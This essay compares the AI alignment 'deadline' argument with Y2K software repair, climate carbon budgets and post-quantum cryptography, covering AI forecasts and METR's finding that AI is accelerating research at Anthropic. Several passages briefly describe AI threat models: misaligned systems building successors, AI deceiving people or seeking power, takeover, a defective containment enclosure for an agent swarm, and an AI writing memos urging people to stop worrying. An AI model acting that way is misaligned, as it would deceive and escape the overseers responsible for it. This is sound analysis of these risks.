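# Y2K repair and climate carbon budgets as precedents for the AI alignment deadline

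## The deadline argument for AI alignment and the two precedents

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Alignment is a separate field because of how companies make these systems. Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, so when it misbehaves, a patient person can find the faulty line. Developers instead train a large language model by setting up a network of billions of numbers and letting an automatic procedure adjust them until the output scores well. The resulting model mostly does what its developers wanted, but nobody can tell from the numbers whether it will keep doing so in situations the training didn't cover.

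Some people who worry about misalignment argue that developers must solve alignment before AI systems become capable enough for a misaligned one to do catastrophic harm. That turns an open-ended research problem into one with a deadline, and people have faced large technical deadlines before. In the 1990s, programmers around the world had to repair software that could not handle dates after 31 December 1999, and they finished in time. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments have aimed to hold global warming to 1.5°C, which leaves only a limited quantity of carbon dioxide to emit. That effort is still under way and is going badly.

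### The race framing

A well-known statement of the argument dates from April 2025 and comes from the head of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, described a race between "interpretability and model intelligence". Interpretability is the attempt to understand the inner workings of AI models, and Amodei compares its goal to an MRI scan. It is only a part of alignment (a scan finds the disease, and something else has to treat it), but the argument has the same shape for the whole field:

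1. AI capability is rising fast. Amodei thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.
2. Past some level of capability, a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe.
3. Alignment is unfinished. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, but within five to ten years.
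4. So researchers must finish alignment before capability reaches the level in premise 2.

The fourth line is the race framing, and the level in premise 2 is the capability deadline. Amodei was worried because his estimate for interpretability, five to ten years from April 2025, meant it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. On his estimates, that could be three to nine years after the systems it should inspect. Anthropic's internal goal was more hopeful. It aimed to have tools by 2027 that reliably detect most problems in a model. Amodei also wanted to delay the capability deadline. He argued that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of a year or two over China, and that it could use part of that lead to get interpretability right.

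The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which in 2025 had the least direct evidence. Amodei acknowledged this, writing that nobody had solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions. He had some sympathy both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. He attributed the lack of evidence to the opacity of the models, which he said hides both the danger and the evidence for it. That may well be right, but a proponent would have to make the same argument if the danger did not exist.

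Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion depends on further assumptions. One is that capability will reach the dangerous level without a government or group of companies halting it first. Amodei does assume this ("We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it"). Another is that the harm would be very hard to undo, since otherwise developers could fix alignment after the first accident, as engineers have done with most technologies. The last is that alignment can be finished. Amodei departs from the stricter versions of the argument here. He wrote that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance in interpretability raises the chance that powerful AI goes well. This version is easier to defend, but it sets much less of a deadline, because it supports doing as much as possible early without defining when the work is done.

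### The two-digit fault

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, came from writing years with two digits. Suppose a program calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1960, it computes 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, which is correct. In 2000 it computes 00 − 60 = −60, as if the year were 1900, sixty years before the person's birth.

A wrong age could cost somebody money. The auditing arm of the US Congress, the General Accounting Office, gave the example of a pensioner in GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000): a system could take a beneficiary born in 1925 to be minus 25 years old and therefore ineligible for benefits that he or she was already receiving. Ages were only one case. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, lists the ordinary things that programs do with dates: sort them, compare them to see whether something has expired, and count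 the days between them. All of these go wrong once the earlier date lies in one century and the later date in the next. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, took the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005, which a faulty program might report as 93. (Subtracting 98 from 05 gives −93, and a program that ignores the minus sign gives 93.)

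The Y2K fault could cause errors well before 2000. Thomas recounts that in 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Winona was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

Storing years as two digits was reasonable at first. In the 1960s storage was expensive, data often sat on punched cards with 80 columns, and leaving out the "19" saved two columns per date. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs and had been proud of the space he saved; according to Thomas's account, it had never occurred to him that they would last more than a few years. The habit continued after memory became cheap, partly because new software had to exchange data with old. Official standards also reinforced it. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) cites a US federal standard of 1968 and a national one of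 1971, both of which allowed two-character years. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning about them in 1971, but the concern took another quarter of a century to become widespread.

Y2K repair was the work done in the 1990s to find, correct and test software that stored years as two digits. Loeb writes that it was next to impossible to predict what a given system would do when it encountered a negative age. The system might keep working normally, since many programs barely use dates, or it might accept the number and fill a database with errors, or it might stop. Thomas, who ran the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services, thought this fault differed from earlier software faults because it could make a great many systems fail at the same time.

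### The carbon budget

Much of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it causes depends on the total ever emitted and hardly at all on when each tonne was emitted. A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions. The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that humanity can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated limit. The budget for an even chance of staying under 1.5°C is larger than the budget for a two-in-three chance, and a budget for 2°C is larger again. Campaigners and journalists often divide the budget by a year's emissions and report the result as the number of years left.

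### How the precedents entered the AI debate

People on both sides of arguments about AI cite Y2K. The most favorable use of it is *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing the dangers of advanced AI. The post builds on Thomas's lecture, and its writer, who works on programming tools and software maintenance, had a mentor who made automatic code-changing tools in the Y2K years. The writer argues that critical systems did fail, but few people noticed because many of them failed in tests before the date. This contradicts the usual story, in which people predicted disaster, the world spent heavily, and nothing happened. According to the post, auditors and large firms pressed everybody else to do the work. Some faults remained in January 2000, but they did not trigger one another. Those who started late avoided serious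 trouble because earlier starters had already paid for better repair tools and forced suppliers to correct their products.

The writer thinks COVID-19 was a practice test of international coordination, on which humanity got "a solid F" in March 2020. Humanity had passed a similar test with Y2K. If the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is the next such test, then Y2K is the example to follow.

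This is a reasonable case, though it relies heavily on one witness. Thomas led Y2K consulting teams and later audited the Y2K programme of the UK's air traffic control service, so he had an unusually good view of the work but also a stake in it being seen as worthwhile. Historians and economists still argue over how much of it was worthwhile.

Sceptics on both the left and the right cite Y2K as a false alarm. Writing from the left in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, Willies (2026) accepts that the date fault was real but says that commercial interests inflated the fear of it. He thinks technology companies are now doing the same with AI to justify investment and layoffs. From the right, Strom (2026) suggests in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up* that somebody planned the September 2026 wave of AI alarm, though he concedes that there is no direct proof. His claim about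 an incident shortly before it, involving a swarm of AI agents, is easier to check. He says that the agents did what they were told and that the enclosure meant to contain them was defective. Somebody who accepts premise 2 could agree with that and be no less worried, since a catastrophe does not require a malicious machine.

In her late 2023 newspaper column *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Noonan wants people to focus on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real", though a few paragraphs earlier she allows that remedies may have prevented a crisis in 2000. An acquaintance of hers theorized that because the New Year passed quietly, people relaxed about computers just before computers began to do serious social damage.

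Climate is also cited both for and against heeding warnings about AI. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom*, a newsletter article hostile to both causes, argues that climate campaigners attached confident dates to their predictions and found new ones when those dates passed. The article also quotes the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He draws the opposite lesson, that because people ignored the early warnings about climate, it would be smart to think AI through.

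### Testing an analogy

It is easy to find both similarities and differences between AI and Y2K. They tell us something about how AI will turn out only if they involve features that helped cause the outcome in the precedent.

The sceptics' comparison between AI and Y2K doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Both came with frightening headlines and with people making money from the fear, but 1999 would have had headlines and consultants whether the fault was serious or trivial. The hopeful comparison can go wrong in the same way. Y2K was a worldwide computing problem that ended well, but we can't take comfort from that without knowing why it ended well.

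The LessWrong post compares the success of Y2K repair with the failure on COVID to find out why they differed. It first suggests that specialists did the Y2K work, whereas COVID demanded something of everyone. But it also gives evidence against this explanation, since Windows 95 needed fixing too, and one British builder had to warn the owners of 870 buildings that their heating, alarms or ventilation might fail. Other explanations are more plausible. The fault did not mutate to get round the repairs, the effort had a definite end, and anyone could set a computer's clock forward and see what would happen. One reader of the post thought this ability to test must have been decisive. Another proposed that Y2K needed a single investment at some point over about three years, while COVID needed decisions within about three weeks and then open-ended effort. That reader added that greenhouse gases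 fit this pattern in part, since people do build solar plants, which is a one-time cost, but do not keep paying to remove CO2 from the air.

Any of these could be right. Y2K and COVID differ in so many ways that no one can identify a cause from those two cases alone, which is the best reason to include climate.

Differences between Y2K and AI should also be judged by whether they help explain why the Y2K repair succeeded. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, notes that Y2K had a known fix and that nobody was emotionally attached to their programs in COBOL, the language of much old business software. The known fix plausibly explains a good deal of the success, while the lack of emotional attachment explains very little. AI may also bring obstacles that Y2K never had. For example, Bryan points out that a date field could not write a persuasive memo telling people to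 stop worrying. The Y2K repair cannot show how people would cope with obstacles it did not face.

Six questions pick out features that could plausibly have made the difference in a deadline problem, and one can put them to Y2K, to climate and to AI alike:

- Who or what sets the date? People plan differently for a date that nobody can move than for an estimate that experts dispute.
- Is the fix known? With a known fix, what remains is labour, and managers can count it and pay for it. Research may not arrive on time at any price.
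- Can anyone test the fix before the date? An early test gives doubters something to look at, and it tells the people doing the work whether their repairs hold.
- Who gains from doing it? An organisation that would suffer from its own neglect has a reason to act without being told. Where the harm falls mostly on others, somebody has to supply a different reason.
- What does a miss cost? The answer could be a bad week, a loss that grows with every year of delay, or something nobody can reverse, and the amount of safety margin worth buying depends on which.
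- Can people recognise success? When prevention works there may be little left to see, and then a disaster that somebody averted looks the same as one that was never coming.

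## Where each deadline comes from

A claim that three years are left has a different basis in each case. The calendar set the Y2K deadline, so anyone could know the date. Climate scientists calculate theirs by taking the carbon budget for a temperature limit that governments chose and dividing what remains by annual emissions. People who worry about AI have to forecast a date, and they don't all forecast the same event.

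### A date on the calendar

No government or company could postpone 1 January 2000. Software projects often run late, and customers normally accept a later delivery, but they could not extend this deadline. Even a finance director who doubted everything the consultants told him about Y2K had to accept the date.

The deadline varied between programs, because many had to handle dates in the next century well before it began. A program that scheduled the payments on a 30-year mortgage had to handle the year 2000 in 1970. One that checked payment cards valid for four years had to do so in 1996, and one that planned the following year's budget had to do so in 1999. To find its real deadlines, an organisation had to subtract the number of years each program looked ahead from 2000.

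Payment cards caused some of the best-known early failures. When banks began to issue cards that expired in 2000, some shop terminals treated them as long expired and refused them. Produce Palace, a grocery near Detroit, sued its till supplier in 1997 because the tills crashed when customers paid with such cards. The next deadlines came from government budgets. Most US states began their 2000 budget year on 1 July 1999, and the federal government followed on 1 October. Other faults could appear only after New Year. For example, a programmer who knew that century years usually are not leap years, but forgot that every fourth one is, would have left out 29 February 2000.

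The early failures gave years of warning and brought some of the faults forward, so repair teams did not face all of them in one week. Repairers could also move the date for a single program, since windowing (keeping two digits and guessing the century) postponed the fault without removing it. But everyone knew when the century would end, and the uncertainty in Y2K was about which systems would break and how badly.

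### A date calculated from a limit

Climate scientists can calculate a deadline because warming is roughly proportional to total CO2 emissions. The warming caused per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 is called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. According to *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets* (Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, 2019), the proportionality holds up to about 7,300 billion tonnes and probably beyond, which easily covers the budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C.

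By 2019, researchers had published many carbon budgets for nominally the same limit, and the budgets disagreed widely because their authors had defined things differently. Rogelj and colleagues proposed a common formula so that people could trace the disagreements. In words, it is:

remaining budget = (limit − past warming − future non-CO2 warming − delayed warming) ÷ TCRE − feedback emissions

- The limit is the temperature rise that people want to stay below, for instance 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level.
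- Past warming is the rise that human activity has caused up to a recent period. Researchers have to separate it from natural swings, such as a hot year during an El Niño.
- Future non-CO2 warming comes from methane and other gases, and also from cleaner air. Sulphur pollution cools the planet, so when countries cut it, warming that it had masked appears. Researchers estimate this term for the moment when net CO2 emissions reach zero.
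- Delayed warming, technically the zero emissions commitment, is what past CO2 would still add after emissions stopped. It could be positive, negative or zero.
- Feedback emissions are an allowance for processes that estimates of TCRE leave out, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, applied this method in June 2026 to the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. They put past warming at 1.24°C, averaged over 2016 to 2025, and future non-CO2 warming at 0.10°C. Their worked example has no entry for delayed warming, which amounts to setting it at zero. The sum then goes as follows:

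1. The warming still available for CO2 is 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C.
2. With a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes.
3. From this they subtract about 220 billion tonnes, made up of 213 that people have already emitted and 7 for feedbacks.
4. That leaves roughly the published figure of 130 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2026.

The 213 billion tonnes in step 3 cover five years of emissions, from about the start of 2021 to the end of 2025. The count starts in 2021 because a ten-year average describes the middle of the decade, so the 360 billion tonnes run from then. Subtracting 220 from 360 gives 140, and rounding accounts for the gap. For example, if past warming were 1.243°C instead of 1.24°C, the answer would fall by about 7 billion tonnes.

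Global emissions in 2025 were about 42 billion tonnes. At that rate, the budget of 130 billion tonnes lasts 3.1 years and runs out early in 2029. This is the source of the "three years left" in headlines. It assumes that emissions stay level until the budget is gone and then stop at once, which nobody expects. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, the same budget would last about six years.

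The carbon budget runs out on a different date from when warming reaches 1.5°C, because delayed warming and non-CO2 gases do not track cumulative CO2 emissions. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and rising by 0.27°C per decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2030.

### How far the calculated date moves

Small changes to the inputs move the date a long way. Each additional hundredth of a degree of past warming cuts the budget by 22 billion tonnes (0.01 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000), or about half a year of emissions. Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C around their 1.24°C. If everything else in the formula stays the same, the world has already exceeded the budget at 1.5°C of past warming, while at 1.0°C the budget grows by more than 500 billion tonnes, nearly thirteen years of current emissions.

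Assumptions about other pollutants matter as much. The central estimate assumes that the world cuts methane emissions by about half and sulphur dioxide emissions by about 80% between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how successful the non-CO2 cuts are, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the entire remaining budget. The meaning of "1.5°C" is also open to some interpretation. As Rogelj and colleagues point out, the Paris Agreement defines neither the pre-industrial period nor how to measure global temperature, and the choice of measure alone can shift the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes.

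In June 2025, the estimated remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C was 130 billion tonnes from the beginning of that year, or a little more than three years of emissions, according to the news report *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years*. A year later the estimate was again 130 billion tonnes, still about three years of emissions, although the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that the new assessment found past warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions.

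Another yearly assessment, the Global Carbon Budget, implies a later deadline. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) puts the remaining budget at 170 billion tonnes, compared with Forster and colleagues' 130 billion for the same limit, odds and start date. The difference is almost a year of emissions, and some of the same scientists worked on both assessments. The next edition came out in November 2026. Its announcement, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, put the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions, which would last from the end of 2026 until roughly the middle of 2030. The budget had fallen by 20 billion tonnes over a year in which people emitted about 43 billion. In Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), two climate scientists report that the new edition's historical fossil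 emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than the previous edition's, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less CO2 than researchers had thought.

Over a longer period, the revisions have mostly reduced the time left. The last full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. It has since fallen by 370 billion. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion tonnes of that fall to emissions, around 100 billion to better modelling of how cleaner air unmasks warming, and most of the rest to higher estimates of past warming. About a third of the fall therefore came from new knowledge rather than emissions.

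The remaining carbon budget is hard to estimate partly because it is so small. When the budget was 500 billion tonnes, an error of a hundredth of a degree amounted to about 4% of it. The same error is now 17%. The percentage has grown because scientists are estimating a small difference between large quantities, not because they have become worse at it. A carbon budget therefore works well for planning decades ahead but much less well as a countdown near the end, when the public pays it most attention.

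### What governments chose

Physics determines the slope, which is how much warming each additional tonne of CO2 causes. It follows that people have to bring net CO2 emissions to about zero to hold warming at any level. The date also depends on a warming limit and a chance of staying within it, which physics does not determine.

The deadline depends most on which temperature limit is chosen. For even odds of staying within the limit, *Global Carbon Budget 2025* gives 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets last about 4, 12 and 25 years. Harm grows with each additional fraction of a degree, both below and above 1.5°C, and there is no known physical threshold at exactly that temperature. Governments chose it as a judgement about how much harm to accept. That is a reasonable way to set a target, but other governments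 could have chosen a different limit and moved the deadline by a decade.

The deadline also depends on the odds one accepts. An 83% chance of staying under 1.5°C requires a budget of only 30 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, which Climate Change Tracker expected to run out within the year. That budget implies a TCRE of about 0.64, so planning for the safer odds means planning for a planet that responds more strongly to CO2. These odds account only for uncertainty in TCRE, not for uncertainty about delayed warming and other gases. A person who says "three years" is accepting a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C without saying so, and slogans such as "12 years left" omit both the limit and the odds.

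### Which event the AI forecasters date

The race framing requires a date for the capability deadline, the point when misalignment could become catastrophic. Most forecasters instead date milestones that are easier to define, and leave readers to judge how close each one is to that point.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the most detailed forecasts. Its definitions ask what an AI company would give up:

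- An automated coder has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher has arrived when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

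The researcher milestone matters because AI could then do most of the work of improving AI, and progress might accelerate as a result. For this group, it is close to the real deadline. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. Anyone who thinks AI also needs robots, money or years of experience outside the laboratory before it can do catastrophic harm will set a later deadline.

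The group's dates moved first later and then earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates, which they thought were as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates. They added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to prevent misunderstanding on this point.

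At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was late 2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

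Then the dates moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly, and Kokotajlo gave even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

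The record of the last year and a half does not fit very well with the sceptical view that forecasters just pick a new date whenever the old one passes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress over that period. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly. Todd found that it would have been quite accurate to expect what they predicted for six months ahead to arrive in six to eighteen months. This record is short, though, and covers progress in AI systems, not catastrophes.

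### What METR found at Anthropic

The group's November revision came mainly from one investigation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

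The main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that this argument fails once unreleased internal models are included.

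The factor of two is uncertain. It could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot read the better case that METR says exists.

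A milestone that is four years away at the old pace would be two years away at twice that pace, nearly three at 1.4 times, and more than three and a half at 1.1 times. These figures assume that the pace rises once and then stays constant.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the alignment deadline will move. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She reasons that capability comes from computing power multiplied by better methods, so if only the methods have sped up, they must have done so by a factor of more than two, perhaps two to three. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. If both matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises her guess for today to about ten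 times. Anthropic staff had informally reported about twelve times. If such gains compound, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely accepted METR's findings but later changed his mind about what they imply. He points out that METR did not rule out growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would naturally give them more computing power, and in one model, doubling the growth of that computing power speeds up overall progress by 1.24 times without any further help from AI. He also doubts the staff reports. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would trade for those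 models, their answers implied a gain of only about 1.3 times, or about 1.1 times for overall progress.

Tadepalli's objection about experiments seems right, and it weakens the claim that AI did 80% of the work, but it explains less of the speed-up itself. Multiplying his two factors gives about 1.4, well short of METR's central estimate, and he accepts that the true gain from AI was probably higher than the survey implies. OpenAI's researchers also compared current models with an older one, GPT-5.2, in the survey, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already doing for them. It seems fair to conclude that progress at Anthropic has sped up substantially and that AI is one of the main causes.

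His other objection matters more for the deadline. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which many people who expect superintelligence later accept is coming. They think AI will then stall for lack of data from fields where nobody can check answers quickly, and METR's report doesn't address that. Forecasters still reacted strongly, though many sceptics did not change their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now saw a potential for AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

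### The missing slope

The climate calculation needs a temperature scale, the current level of warming (1.24°C), a limit (1.5°C) and an estimate of how much warming a given amount of CO2 emissions causes (TCRE). AI forecasters have several scales and a rough idea of the current position, but they have no accepted limit and no stable estimate of how far a given amount of human activity moves AI along a scale.

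One of the scales is METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The horizon doubles every few months. For a while, the AI Futures Project dated the automated coder by choosing the horizon it would need and counting the doublings required to reach it. But Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his own estimate of it from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he then believed, that change brings the date forward by about six months. A hundredth of a degree of warming has an effect of the same size on the carbon budget, but climate scientists have to measure that warming, while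 Kokotajlo's change was a judgement.

TCRE stays nearly constant over thousands of billions of tonnes of emissions, but AI trends have not stayed constant for even five years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024, and warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. AI also now contributes to its own improvement, so the rate of improvement may depend on how capable AI already is. Climate feedbacks raise a similar problem, but they reduce the budget above by only 7 billion tonnes.

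In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the results ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Because the methods share much of their evidence, especially METR's report and figures from Anthropic, their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it appears. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's main model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied at under 4%. The forecasters acknowledged this and looked for the fault, but reached no firm conclusion.

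Even if we knew exactly when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, we would still have to estimate how long after that a system's misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Governments were able to write 1.5°C into a treaty, but nobody has set an equivalent threshold for dangerous AI capability, and no institution has the authority to do so. This uncertainty doesn't show that the deadline is distant or imaginary. But "the budget runs out in 2029" already depends on a good deal of judgement, and "alignment must be finished by 2027" depends on far more.

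### People who can move the date

When climate scientists say how many years are left, they usually add the condition "at current emissions." AI forecasts need a similar condition because their dates depend on how much computing power companies buy, how much of the research they hand over to AI and whether anyone chooses to slow down. Lifland and colleagues state that their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they want companies to slow down. Headlines tend to drop such conditions, which makes a forecast of what people will do look like a fact about nature.

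The AI date should be easier to move in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, while billions of people emit CO2. But those companies also react to forecasts. A laboratory that expects its rivals to automate research in 2027 has a reason to hurry, and hurrying helps make the forecast come true. A carbon budget has no comparable effect on a power station. Whether companies would agree to slow down depends on their incentives and can't be predicted from the forecasts alone.

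Developers can also tie precautions to an event instead of a date. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. By Cotra's account, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. This avoids having to forecast the year, but somebody still has to notice the event, and people can disagree about whether it has happened even when they have the internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra read the November evidence as showing that Anthropic had already passed the main threshold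 too. Days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the main threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models.

### A deadline that regulators set

The change to post-quantum cryptography is a useful case between Y2K and AI because the threat has no known date, but the work to prepare for it does. Most secure communication has relied on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody knows when someone will build one, and estimates of how large it must be have changed. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a common type of key would take 20 million quantum bits, the basic units of such a machine.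 In 2025 Gidney reduced that estimate to fewer than a million, so the threat may arrive sooner even if hardware improves no faster than expected.

Users of encryption can't wait until a quantum computer can break it, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed adding the number of years data must stay secret to the number of years the change will take. If the total is more than the time until the machine arrives, the user is already late. Suppose that medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs 8 years to change its systems. If the machine arrives in 2045, the hospital had to start by 2017. The deadline comes earlier for data that must stay secret longer, just as the Y2K deadline came earlier for mortgage programs, which had to handle dates many years ahead.

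Regulators set fixed deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptography, although it is uncertain when a quantum computer will be able to break it. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three replacement standards in August 2024, and that November it proposed to discourage some of the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow all of them after 2035. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to have a plan by 2028, finish the most important changes by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. The 2035 date is a compromise between the risk of being late and the time that large organisations need to replace old equipment, not a prediction of when a quantum computer will break anything. It also gives managers a date to budget for, much as 1 January 2000 did.

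The date is workable because the rule can also list what to install. NIST could publish the replacements before setting the date, so an auditor who visits a bank in 2035 can check which methods it uses. A regulator could write a year into a rule about AI just as easily, but has no approved alignment method to require.

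## How Y2K repair was planned, done and tested

Y2K managers had an approved method to follow. Federal agencies and many other organisations used GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), which divides the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. GAO considered the problem massive but "not technically challenging", and most of the guide's advice is about lists, schedules and who is responsible for what.

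Planners worked backwards from 1 January 2000. Acceptance tests, the last ones before a system goes into use, had to end by the autumn of 1999. Testing could take more than a year in all, so programmers had to finish their repairs by mid-1998. Yet by the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 major federal departments and agencies had completed the assessment phase, which comes before any repairs. GAO attributed about 70% of the expected federal cost to the half that had not.

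### Awareness and assessment

The awareness phase was mostly about getting senior managers to back the project. Without their backing, the computer staff might not get enough money or any cooperation from other departments. GAO told each agency to appoint a Y2K manager, set up a council to settle disputes over priorities, and issue a formal directive. Most federal computing departments lacked the basic practices for running a project this large, and GAO accepted that there might not be time to develop them.

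In the assessment phase, an agency made an inventory of everything that might process a date. For each system, it recorded which part of the agency's work relied on it, who owned it, what language and machines it used, and which other systems it exchanged data with. It also recorded whether anyone still had the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. GAO classed a system without source code as impossible to repair. Many organisations had lost track of their source code. Thomas spoke to 60 IT directors from one large British group, and none of them was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Typically, programmers had kept the corrected versions in their own directories, without documentation, and had then left.

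The inventory also had to cover equipment that few people thought of as computers, such as lifts and telephone exchanges. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Most of these devices were harmless, but somebody had to check them. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only about 83 used dates. About three of those (4%) had a fault that mattered in 2000.

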